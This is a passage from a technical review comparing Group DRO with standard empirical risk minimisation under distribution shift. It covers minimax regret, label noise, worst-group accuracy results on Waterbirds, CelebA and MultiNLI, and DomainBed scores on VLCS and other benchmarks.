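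Rosenfeld and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about ERM from a game with many rounds. In each round a learner chooses a model, an adversary chooses a mixture of domains, and the learner can then retrain. The learner's performance is measured by its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. For strongly convex losses, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate than ERM without further assumptions. Leave-one-out testing on VLCS has no later rounds in which to retrain, so the theorem does not predict its results. Rosenfeld and colleagues also consider worst-case aims too conservative for many uses, because nobody expects an adversary to pick the next test domain.

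### Regret, and a choice driven by noise

Within the mixtures, Group DRO does what it promises, but a low worst-case loss may not be the right thing to want. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, compare it with regret, also called excess risk. A model's regret on a distribution P is its expected loss there minus the lowest expected loss that any allowed model reaches there:

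Regret_P(f) = R_P(f) − min over f′ of R_P(f′)

Here R_P(f) is the expected loss of model f on P. A regret of zero means that no allowed model has a lower expected loss on P, however high that loss is.

Their Proposition 1 uses two distributions of a single number. The first always yields 0.1, and the second yields 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must use the same estimate for both, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

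For the constant, the estimate 0.3 has a loss of (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04, and 0.6 has a loss of 0.25. For the coin, 0.3 is wrong by 0.3 half the time and by 0.7 the other half, so its loss is (0.09 + 0.49)/2 = 0.29. The loss of 0.6 is (0.36 + 0.16)/2 = 0.26.

| Estimate | Loss, constant | Loss, coin | Worst loss | Regret, constant | Regret, coin | Worst regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
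| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Minimising the worst loss selects 0.6 over 0.3, which lowers the loss on the coin by 0.03 but raises the loss on the constant by 0.21. The coin's loss equals (f − 0.5)² + 0.25 for any estimate f, where 0.25 is the coin's variance, which no estimate can reduce. Subtracting this variance leaves coin losses of 0.04 for 0.3 and 0.01 for 0.6. The constant then becomes the worst case for 0.6, and 0.3 has the lower worst loss. Irreducible noise therefore determined the original choice, although neither estimate predicted the coin badly.

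Ordinary training would have chosen 0.3. With equal shares of the two distributions, the average loss is 0.165 for 0.3 and 0.255 for 0.6, and 0.3 has the lower average until the coin supplies 87.5% of the data. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* that subtracting each group's lowest possible loss makes no difference to ERM, because it shifts every model's average loss by the same constant. In a worst-case objective, the subtraction can change which group counts as the worst.

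The effect gets stronger when any estimate is allowed. If the noisy distribution has mean 0.5 and variance v, the estimate with the lowest worst loss is 0.3 when v is 0, 0.4 when v is 0.08, and 0.5 when v is 0.16 or more, at which point the constant has no influence. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general condition for linear regression. If the best model for one group has a loss on every other group no higher than the first group's noise variance, Group DRO selects exactly that model. The coin example meets this condition, because the estimate 0.5 has a loss of 0.16 on the constant and the coin's variance is 0.25.

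Mo and colleagues also looked for this behaviour in data on 41,799 patients from 100 American kidney transplant centres. They predicted the time until a transplant failed or the patient died. On the original data, ERM had a slightly lower worst-case regret than Group DRO and the two other methods they tried. They then added random noise to the outcomes at the centre whose outcomes the regressions fitted worst. As the noise grew, Group DRO's worst-case regret rose markedly faster than the other methods' did. These were linear models of a numerical outcome, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to image classifiers.

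The mechanism also applies to cross-entropy. Suppose one domain has five classes and 10% of its labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other four classes. The best general rule then gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9 when the label is right and 0.025 when it is wrong, for an average loss of 0.46. The network might still have plenty to learn from a clean domain with a loss of 0.40, but that loss is 0.06 lower. If the difference persists and the step size is 0.01, the mislabelled domain has about 20 times the clean domain's weight after 5,000 steps. The difference widens as the clean domain's loss falls. The calculation assumes that regularisation stops the network from memorising the wrong labels.

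Agarwal and Zhang find the same weakness in Group DRO's guarantees. Apart from sampling error, its bound limits the loss on every distribution to the same value, the lowest achievable worst-case loss. If one distribution is very noisy, that value is high, and a model could do needlessly badly on a clean distribution without violating the bound. A bound on regret instead adjusts to each distribution's noise level.

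Regret can also support guarantees somewhat beyond mixtures of the training domains. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* considers domains that share the same distribution of inputs and differ only in how the outcome depends on them. A limit on worst-case regret covers any new domain whose average outcome, for each input, is a fixed mixture of those in training. The same extension can fail for squared error unless the noise is equal everywhere. The domains in VLCS do not share the same distribution of inputs. Mo and colleagues instead treat the observed groups as a sample from a larger population, and their guarantee tightens as the number of groups grows. Their experiments used 25 to 400 groups, compared with three in a VLCS training run.

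### Where the worst loss chooses better

Low regret is not always preferable. In Agarwal and Zhang's own Example 1, which has two distributions and three models, minimising the worst-case loss arguably selects the right model. The table uses 0.01 for a small constant in their example.

| Model | Loss on P₁ | Loss on P₂ | Worst loss | Worst regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f₁ | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
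| f₂ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| f₃ | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimising the worst regret selects f₂, which is better than f₃ by 0.01 on P₁ but worse by 0.50 on P₂. Minimising the worst loss selects f₃. The regret criterion prefers f₂ because f₁ has zero loss on P₁, which gives both f₂ and f₃ a regret of about 0.5 there. The 0.01 difference between them on P₁ then decides the choice, despite the much larger difference on P₂. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this can arise in practice when the best models for different distributions vary greatly, possibly because of overfitting.

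With equal shares of P₁ and P₂, ERM also selects f₃. But once P₁ supplies more than about 54% of the data, f₁ has the lowest average loss, so ERM selects it despite its loss of 1.00 on P₂. Group DRO was designed to prevent this failure, where a modest imbalance in the data leads ERM to select a model that fails on one distribution.

The choice between loss and regret depends on why the groups' lowest possible losses differ. If they differ because of noise, subtracting each group's lowest loss removes error that no model could avoid. If a group's lowest loss comes from a specialised model that is useless elsewhere, subtracting it makes the group look neglected even though no acceptable shared model could serve it better. Regret is also harder to use in practice, because the lowest possible losses are unknown and have to be estimated.

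### Few examples, a harder task or wrong labels

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected loss into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the loss that no learning algorithm can remove. Bias is the systematic error of the models that an algorithm tends to produce, and variance comes from their dependence on the particular training sample. All three add to the loss that Group DRO uses to set its weights, but giving a group extra weight affects each of them differently.

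A group with few examples tends to have high variance, especially in a large network. With enough regularisation, extra weight can correct for such a group's small influence under ERM, but it cannot supply new information. In Waterbirds, for example, few images show waterbirds on land, and collecting more of them would do more to reduce the variance than giving the existing ones extra weight.

A harder task may leave bias that training can still remove. A model may need finer features to recognise a chair in a cluttered room than one on its own in the middle of the picture. If the network can learn those features, extra weight on the cluttered scenes encourages it to do so. But some difficulty lies in the inputs. Konti and colleagues show that if two groups of patients come from the same population and one has additional medical tests, the lowest achievable loss for that group is equal to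 or lower than the other's. Similarly, a chair that occupies a few blurred pixels gives the model less information. In linear regression, *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) finds that gaps caused by noisy inputs persist even with more data or a separate model for each group, so extra weight cannot close them either.

Wrong labels are the worst case for reweighting. If a group's label errors are random, giving the group extra weight doesn't change the lowest loss achievable on it, and makes the shared model fit the other groups less well. If annotators consistently made the same mistake, the extra weight trains the model to repeat it.

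Chen and colleagues prove that when noise levels differ between groups, no model can have equal expected losses across them without additional information or more bias or variance in at least one group. Making the losses more equal can therefore mean making predictions worse for the less noisy group. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own method, which does not distinguish underfitting from inherent noise and may make predictions equally bad in every domain.

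Training a separate model on one group gives a rough check of whether extra weight would help that group. If a model trained only on SUN09 does no better on new SUN09 images than the shared model, extra weight on SUN09 may help little. The check is less reliable for small groups, because a separate model can't learn from the other data and its loss may be well above the lowest possible. Konti and colleagues lower their estimates of each group's lowest possible loss by a margin for sampling error, which is larger for smaller groups, because too high an estimate would understate how much the group could still improve.

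## Experiments on data with a known misleading cue

Group DRO is well suited to datasets with a known misleading cue. A model that relies on the cue can improve on the groups where it fails by learning other features of the images or sentences that predict the correct label.

### Groups made from the label and the cue

Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO on two image datasets and one text dataset. In each, a group is one combination of the correct label and the misleading cue.

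| Dataset | Label | Cue | Training examples | Smallest group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Male or female | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neutral | Negation word or none | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word |

In Waterbirds, 95% of the training birds appear on a background that matches their type. A model that used only the background would get about 95% of the training images right but every waterbird on land wrong.

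The cues in the other two datasets occur naturally. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, in which 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing", the pair is a contradiction 76% of the time, compared with about 30% otherwise.

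### Regularisation and the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, ResNet-50 on the images and the language model BERT on the text. They first used standard settings and trained until the models had fitted the training data. They then increased the L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared length of the parameter vector to the loss. The multiple was 10,000 times its usual value for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. In a third set of runs, they stopped early, after a single pass through the data for the image models. All figures below are test accuracies in per cent.

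| Dataset and training | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
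| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, Group DRO had the same worst-group accuracy as empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on CelebA and almost the same on MultiNLI. Both methods had reached at least 99% training accuracy in every group, so there was little loss left for the group weights to act on. On Waterbirds, however, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 16.9 points higher, even though both models classified every training image correctly. The group weights can evidently affect which of the many perfect fits a real network reaches, an effect that theorems rule out for linear and very wide networks.

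Regularisation made ERM worse on the rare groups of both image datasets. When a network can't fit every example, ERM fits the rare ones poorly because they add little to the average loss. Under the strong penalty, ERM's training accuracy on its worst Waterbirds group was 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. Because regularisation also narrowed the generalisation gap, Group DRO also performed well on new images from the rare groups.

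The type of regularisation also mattered. On MultiNLI, a stronger L2 penalty on BERT gave results similar to or worse than those with no penalty, and the improvement came from early stopping.

### The price in average accuracy

The group adjustment, which gives small groups extra priority, raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% under the strong penalty. It also lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gap between training and test accuracy varied less across groups, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8% and average accuracy barely changed.

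For their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and stopping time separately for ERM, reweighting (here, sampling every group equally often) and Group DRO. They also tuned the group adjustment for Group DRO.

| Dataset | Measure | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
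| CelebA | Average | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | Average | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO had lower average accuracy than ERM, by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI, but its worst-group accuracy was higher by 27.7, 41.1 and 11.3 points respectively. Compared with reweighting on Waterbirds, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 3.4 points higher and its average accuracy was 1.6 points lower. The 3.4-point gain is only about twice its standard error, so it's less certain than the gain over ERM.

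The drop in average accuracy from ERM to group DRO depends on how the average is computed. The Waterbirds test set contains equal numbers of each bird type on the two backgrounds, but Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group's accuracy by that group's share of the training set. Landbirds on land therefore count for 73% of the average and waterbirds on land for 1.2%. If waterbirds on land are ERM's worst group, group DRO has the higher average accuracy once their share of the test images passes about 12%, provided the other groups keep their relative proportions.

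### Simple balancing and stronger baselines

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) asked whether changing the group weights during training was necessary. They compared Group DRO with two simpler methods that use the same group labels. One samples all groups equally often, and the other, subsampling, discards examples before training until every group is the size of the smallest. They added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, in which the task is to recognise toxic online comments and the cue is whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and dataset, and ran each combination five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

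| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampling of groups | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

MultiNLI was the only dataset on which Group DRO was clearly better than balancing. On the other three, the methods that use group labels differed by no more than the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, subsampling leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images, yet it gave the highest worst-group accuracy in the table. It was also about seven times faster per pass through the data than Group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that either the tasks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the extra data. Pretraining probably helps, because a network that can already recognise birds needs few examples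 to learn which features to use.

They offer an explanation for MultiNLI, where only about 7% of sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling would remove this mild cue but discard about 96% of the data, and they argue that equal sampling has a similar effect when training stops early. Group DRO can weight the groups according to their losses instead of equally. This explanation is a conjecture, but Sagawa and colleagues also thought that equal sampling overemphasised the rare groups of MultiNLI.

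The strength of the ERM baseline matters at least as much as the choice between balancing and Group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues' ERM reached 85.5% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 79.7% on the worst CelebA group, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% for Sagawa and colleagues' tuned ERM. Both teams chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, but Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely, which probably explains part of the difference. For example, they tried batch sizes from 2 to 128, and their best ERM run on Waterbirds used batches of 4, whereas the earlier experiments all used 128. With the stronger baseline, Group DRO's advantage over ERM shrinks to 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 7.2 on CelebA.

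Results in later papers vary much more for ERM than for Group DRO. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, report worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 63.2% for ERM and 90.7% for Group DRO, close to the original figures. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies for Group DRO of 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, with average accuracies of 92.7% and 92.6%. A reader of only one of these papers could conclude that Group DRO improves accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group by anything from 2 to 28 points.

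The method of balancing the data also matters. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compares discarding examples from large groups, repeating examples from small ones and giving the small ones more weight. In one image network, the choice affected results on the rare groups of Waterbirds and CelebA. When classes were balanced instead of groups, average accuracy was nearly the same under every method.

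### More groups and more classes

In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), Joshi, Xue and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models on Waterbirds, CelebA and three datasets with more groups. In their SpuCoAnimals dataset, the classes are landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs, and the misleading cue is the background. In SpuCoSun, the classes are kinds of place, such as residential or recreational, and the cue is an object that an image generator added to the scene.

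| Dataset | Classes | Groups | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 97.8 | 94.3 | 80.1 | 85.7 |
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 83.4 | 91.4 | 78.7 | 89.4 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 96.4 | 92.7 | 56.8 | 78.9 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 75.8 | 75.1 | 39.0 | 67.1 |
| SpuCoSun | 4 | 16 | 96.0 | 78.2 | 29.3 | 65.5 |

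Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on all five datasets, but on SpuCoSun it lowered average accuracy by 17.8 points. In that dataset, 98.5% of the training images in each class contain the object that goes with the class, and these images have the same weight in the average. Using the object as a shortcut therefore gives high average accuracy, and a model that stops using it has to recognise the kind of place, which is evidently harder. ERM's low average on CelebA probably has a different cause, since Joshi and colleagues chose all settings by worst-group accuracy.

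Joshi and colleagues found that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, averaged over all the methods they tested, was at most 5 points on datasets with four groups, nearly 10 with eight and 18 with 16. They acknowledge that the datasets also differ in other ways, so the trend doesn't establish that having more groups causes the larger gap.

Each class in SpuCoSun has three rare groups of the same size, but Joshi and colleagues found that Group DRO had given them very different weights by the end of training. They suspect that the model overfits one rare group instead of learning features that work for all three. Simple balancing, which keeps the weights equal, reached 69.9% on the worst SpuCoSun group, compared with 65.5% for Group DRO. It also did better on three of the other four datasets, the exception being CelebA. In a version of SpuCoSun with a simpler cue, however, the two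 methods were nearly equal, at 64.4% and 64.7%.

### Other kinds of shift and other measures

A misleading cue is only one reason why a model may fail when the proportions of groups change. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They distinguish four kinds of shift in terms of the class and of attributes, which are properties such as the background or a patient's sex:

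- spurious correlation, where an attribute predicts the class in training but not in the test data
- attribute imbalance, where some attributes are rare in training
- class imbalance, where some classes are rare in training
- attribute generalisation, where some attributes appear only in the test data

Yang and colleagues' main results are for the case in which the attributes are unlabelled. Group DRO then has to use the classes as its groups, so these results don't measure what it can do with groups that separate the cue from the label. Its worst-group accuracy still averaged 64.5% over the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ERM. The largest gain was on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, from 41.7% with ERM to 74.7% with Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy also rose from 57.6% to 68.3% on CelebA and from 69.1% to 73.1% on Waterbirds. Group DRO improved considerably when it had attribute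 labels for the training data.

The methods consistently improved results on spurious correlation and class imbalance, but they helped little on attribute imbalance and did even worse on attribute generalisation. Three of the image datasets have attributes that appear only in the test data, which makes them the closest of the 12 to a held-out domain. On these three, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy differed from ERM's by −3.9, −0.4 and +3.4 points.

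Yang and colleagues divided each network into the layers that compute features and the final classifier that uses them, and balanced the training of each part separately. Balancing only the classifier improved worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance. In these cases, ordinary training had apparently produced useful features, but the classifier weighted them wrongly. Under attribute generalisation, balancing either part lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Reweighting the training data can't do much if the features needed for an unseen attribute are missing.

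Worst-group accuracy also leaves out some kinds of error. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. Among the models that Yang and colleagues trained, those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Model A flags 30 of the sick patients and 10 healthy ones, while model B flags 45 sick patients and 95 healthy ones. With the sick and the healthy as the two groups, worst-group accuracy is 60% for A and 90% for B. But 75% of the patients A flags are sick, compared with 32% of those B flags. Which model is better depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

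### Choosing settings with few rare examples

The results of all these experiments can depend on how settings are chosen. When Idrissi and colleagues chose them by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 14.9 points across their four datasets. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the highest worst-class accuracy is a partial remedy that needs no group labels. On average across six datasets, this method fell 1.8 points short of the best possible choice, while choosing by overall accuracy fell 15.0 points short.

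Tuning is unusually easy on Waterbirds because its validation set is balanced like its test set and contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data.

Delzer and Bender (2026) tested that harder case in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. For four of their five tasks, they used 800 training and 200 validation images, with only eight training and two validation images in each rare group. They made two versions of each of these tasks, one with a rare group in both classes and one with a rare group in a single class. The fifth task, classifying ovarian follicles, used an existing medical dataset with at least 93 training images per group. Delzer and Bender trained small networks from scratch with ERM,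 then continued training them with Group DRO. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after Group DRO.

| Task | Cue | Rare group in both classes | Rare group in one class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bright or dark square | Background brightness | 1.8 → 50.3 | 12.0 → 58.8 |
| Smiling or not | Strength of a watermark | 7.3 → 4.8 | 1.0 → 42.7 |
| Blond or not | Male or female | 38.2 → 39.4 | 40.6 → 43.0 |
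| Cancer in tissue | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 9.2 → 53.9 | 42.1 → 75.6 |

On the follicles, where the cue is size, worst-group accuracy rose from 48.1% to 66.7%. Group DRO therefore helped in eight of the nine settings, often by a large amount, even with only eight images per rare group. It did very little for hair colour, although it had gained 41 points on the full CelebA dataset in the original comparison. The full dataset has 1,387 blond men, but the earlier experiments also used a larger, pretrained network, so the number of rare examples may not be the only reason for the difference. Delzer and Bender got better results overall with a method that generates altered images to fill the rare groups.

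With two validation images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes it a poor guide for choosing settings. Delzer and Bender saw signs of this when they repeated the experiments with group labels inferred from the networks' behaviour. On two tasks, Group DRO's average accuracy across groups was higher with the inferred labels than with the true ones. They attribute such reversals mainly to unreliable model selection.

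### Conditions for the gains

Group DRO's gains depend largely on regularisation that keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with a weak penalty and no early stopping, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points on average. Subsampling lost only 1.5 points, because it removes the misleading pattern from the data before training. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy also tended to peak early and then decline, which makes long training runs a particular risk for the method.

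The groups also have to separate examples where the cue works from examples where it fails, though the separation can be imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA by replacing the male or female label with whether the person was wearing lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% with ERM. Ghosal and Li allow an image to belong partly to several groups, because some images, such as Waterbirds backgrounds with both land and water, don't fit any single one. The photo collections in VLCS are much less suitable as groups because they don't separate images by any misleading cue.

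The test data have to match the training groups in content as well as in name. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species in the rare group of Waterbirds between training and testing, but kept the type of bird and the background the same. Most of the existing methods it tested lost a noticeable amount of worst-group accuracy.

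## Benchmark comparisons: VLCS and four other image collections

On domain benchmarks, Group DRO's groups are whole training domains instead of combinations of a label and a cue. The usual testing framework is DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in 2020. On four of the five DomainBed benchmarks compared here, including VLCS, Group DRO and ERM score so similarly that their order often depends on how researchers choose the settings. Group DRO is clearly worse on DomainNet.

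### How DomainBed compares methods

Before DomainBed, papers on domain generalisation used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings, so their results were hard to compare. For DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine methods on the five benchmarks and on two datasets of handwritten digits. On the five benchmarks, they fine-tuned the same pretrained ResNet-50 with every method, using the same random crops, flips and colour changes. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and each held-out domain. They ran the whole study three times, with new settings, starting parameters and data splits each time, and trained 45,900 networks in total. The ± figures in their results are standard errors over the three repetitions.

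DomainBed has three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations:

- Training-domain validation pools the 20% of images set aside from each training domain and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation favours settings that work on a domain left out of training. With Caltech101 held out for testing, researchers train three models for each combination, each on two of the other sources, and test each model on the third. They then take the combination with the best average and retrain it on all three sources.
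- Test-domain validation keeps the model with the highest accuracy on images set aside from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark a method, but it indicates how much better selection might help. They allow one look at these images per combination and use only the final checkpoint, which rules out early stopping.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which introduced DomainBed, also argues that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without its own selection rule. Training-domain validation selects models by their average accuracy on pooled images, so it can reject a model that does better on the worst training domain, which is what Group DRO tries to improve. On data with misleading cues, choosing settings by average accuracy also lowered Group DRO's worst-group accuracy considerably. Keeping the model with the highest accuracy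 on its worst training domain would match Group DRO's objective more closely, but this isn't one of DomainBed's three selection rules.

The way DomainBed samples images also affects the comparison. At each step, it draws one batch from every training domain, so Caltech101 contributes as many images as VOC2007, which is more than twice its size. ERM averages the loss over these batches, so it already gives the domains equal weight. On Waterbirds, sampling groups equally was enough to achieve most of Group DRO's improvement over ERM. In DomainBed, Group DRO differs from ERM only in changing the domain weights according to the losses.

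Whole domains can be the wrong groups even when the misleading cue is known. One of the digit datasets resembles the coloured digits that Krueger and colleagues used. Colour predicts the label correctly 80% and 90% of the time in two of its domains, but only 10% of the time in the third. Shape predicts it correctly about 75% of the time in all three. When the third domain is held out, colour is the better predictor in both training domains, and therefore in every mixture of them. With training-domain validation, ERM and Group DRO both scored 10.0% on the third domain, the same as a model that relies entirely on colour. With test-domain validation, they scored 30.0% and 37.4%, both worse than random guessing between the two classes. Groups defined by label and colour, like those in Waterbirds, would have separated the digits on which colour is misleading from the rest.

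### Settings that matter for Group DRO

Group DRO did best on Waterbirds and CelebA with much stronger regularisation than usual. In DomainBed, the L2 penalty (or weight decay) is zero by default, and the random search covers values from 0.000001 to 0.01. Sagawa and colleagues used penalties of 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, which are 100 and 10 times the top of that range. The values aren't strictly comparable, because the two teams used different optimisers. DomainBed also regularises its models by randomly changing the images and by using dropout, which randomly ignores some of the network's features during training.

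The length of training matters too. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) gives 5,000 steps as DomainBed's normal length. With the default of 32 images per domain at each step, that is about 75 passes through the training images of VLCS but only about two through those of DomainNet. A ResNet-50 can probably nearly fit the VLCS images in 75 passes, which would leave the group weights little loss to act on. On DomainNet the training losses probably stay well above zero, so the weights continue to affect training.

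The remaining setting is η, the step size for the group weights. Its default is 0.01, but the 2020 paper gives its random search range as 0.1 to 10 in the list of settings and 0.001 to 0.1 in the code example. Suppose one domain's loss stays 0.1 above another's. After 5,000 steps, its weight is about 1.6 times the other's with η = 0.001 and about 150 times with η = 0.01. The ratio reaches 150 after about 500 steps with η = 0.1 and after about five steps with η = 10. Under the lower range, some of the 20 trials would resemble ERM, while under the higher range every trial would soon concentrate on a single domain if the difference persisted.

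### Scores on the five benchmarks

The baseline scores that papers now usually quote come from a slightly later set of DomainBed runs. *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation* (Hemati, Beitollahi and colleagues, 2023) reprints them for every benchmark except TerraIncognita. The later TerraIncognita scores below are from *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026). The last row gives results from new runs by Wong and colleagues. Each cell gives the average accuracy over the held-out domains, with ERM first and Group DRO second.

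| Runs and selection rule | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020, training-domain | 77.4 / 77.2 | 85.7 / 84.1 | 67.5 / 66.9 | 47.2 / 47.0 | 41.2 / 33.7 |
| 2020, leave-one-domain-out | 76.8 / 77.5 | 83.3 / 83.1 | 67.3 / 67.1 | 46.2 / 42.5 | 40.8 / 32.8 |
| 2020, test-domain | 77.8 / 77.4 | 87.1 / 87.2 | 67.1 / 67.7 | 52.7 / 53.1 | 41.6 / 34.0 |
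| Later, training-domain | 77.5 / 76.7 | 85.5 / 84.4 | 66.5 / 66.0 | 46.1 / 43.2 | 40.9 / 33.3 |
| Later, leave-one-domain-out | 77.2 / 77.9 | 83.0 / 83.5 | 65.7 / 65.2 | – | 40.6 / 33.0 |
| Later, test-domain | 77.6 / 77.4 | 86.7 / 87.1 | 66.4 / 66.2 | – | 41.3 / 33.4 |
| 2024 rerun, test-domain | 76.5 / 77.0 | 84.7 / 84.8 | 64.5 / 65.1 | 51.2 / 51.3 | 33.5 / 30.9 |

Group DRO scores lower than ERM in all seven DomainNet comparisons. On the other four benchmarks, it scores higher in 11 of 26, and most of the differences are under one point. How often it leads on these four depends heavily on the selection rule. It leads in none of the eight comparisons under training-domain validation, three of seven under leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, and eight of 11 under test-domain validation. This suggests that the search often includes Group DRO models that do as well as ERM on the new domain,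 but that accuracy on the training domains is a poor way to identify them. The comparisons aren't independent, though, since different rules choose among many of the same networks.

To save computation, the 2024 rerun did not fully repeat the earlier experiments. Wong and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with ERM, froze it, and then used each method to train only a small network on the frozen features for 500 steps. Group DRO therefore couldn't change the features ResNet-50 had learned, and its group weights had a tenth of the usual steps to drift apart. The reported standard errors cover five repetitions but are probably too small, because all the methods started from the same pretrained features.

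### VLCS by held-out source

On VLCS, the later runs with training-domain validation show the largest loss for Group DRO:

| Held-out source | ERM | Group DRO | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caltech101 | 97.7 ± 0.4 | 97.3 ± 0.3 | −0.4 |
| LabelMe | 64.3 ± 0.9 | 63.4 ± 0.9 | −0.9 |
| SUN09 | 73.4 ± 0.5 | 69.5 ± 0.8 | −3.9 |
| VOC2007 | 74.6 ± 1.3 | 76.7 ± 0.7 | +2.1 |
| Average | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 76.7 ± 0.6 | −0.8 |

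SUN09 accounts for the whole drop. Over the other three sources, Group DRO's average is about 0.3 points higher than ERM's. Group DRO is designed to help the worst group, but it slightly lowers accuracy on LabelMe, the worst held-out source for both methods.

The difference in the average could easily be due to chance. It is 0.8 points, with a combined standard error of about 0.7. With only three repetitions, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about three points to a gain of just over one. In the 2020 runs, the difference was 0.2 points, with a similar standard error.

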